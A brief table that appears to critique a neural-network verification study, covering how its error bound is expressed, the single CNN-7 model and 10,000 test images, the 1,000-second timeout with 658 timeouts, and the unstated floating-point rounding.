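| How does it measure the error: as a ratio, a difference or a share of the range, and as an average or a worst case? | in percentage points of images, at most 6.58, with no information about U − f* |
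| Which networks and inputs did the authors test, and how did they choose them? | one CNN-7 with certified training, on the 10,000 test images |
| What was the time limit, and where did the timeouts go? | 1,000 seconds per image, with 658 timeouts reported separately |
| Which arithmetic does the proof cover? | the network as a mathematical function, checked in floating point with no stated rounding direction |
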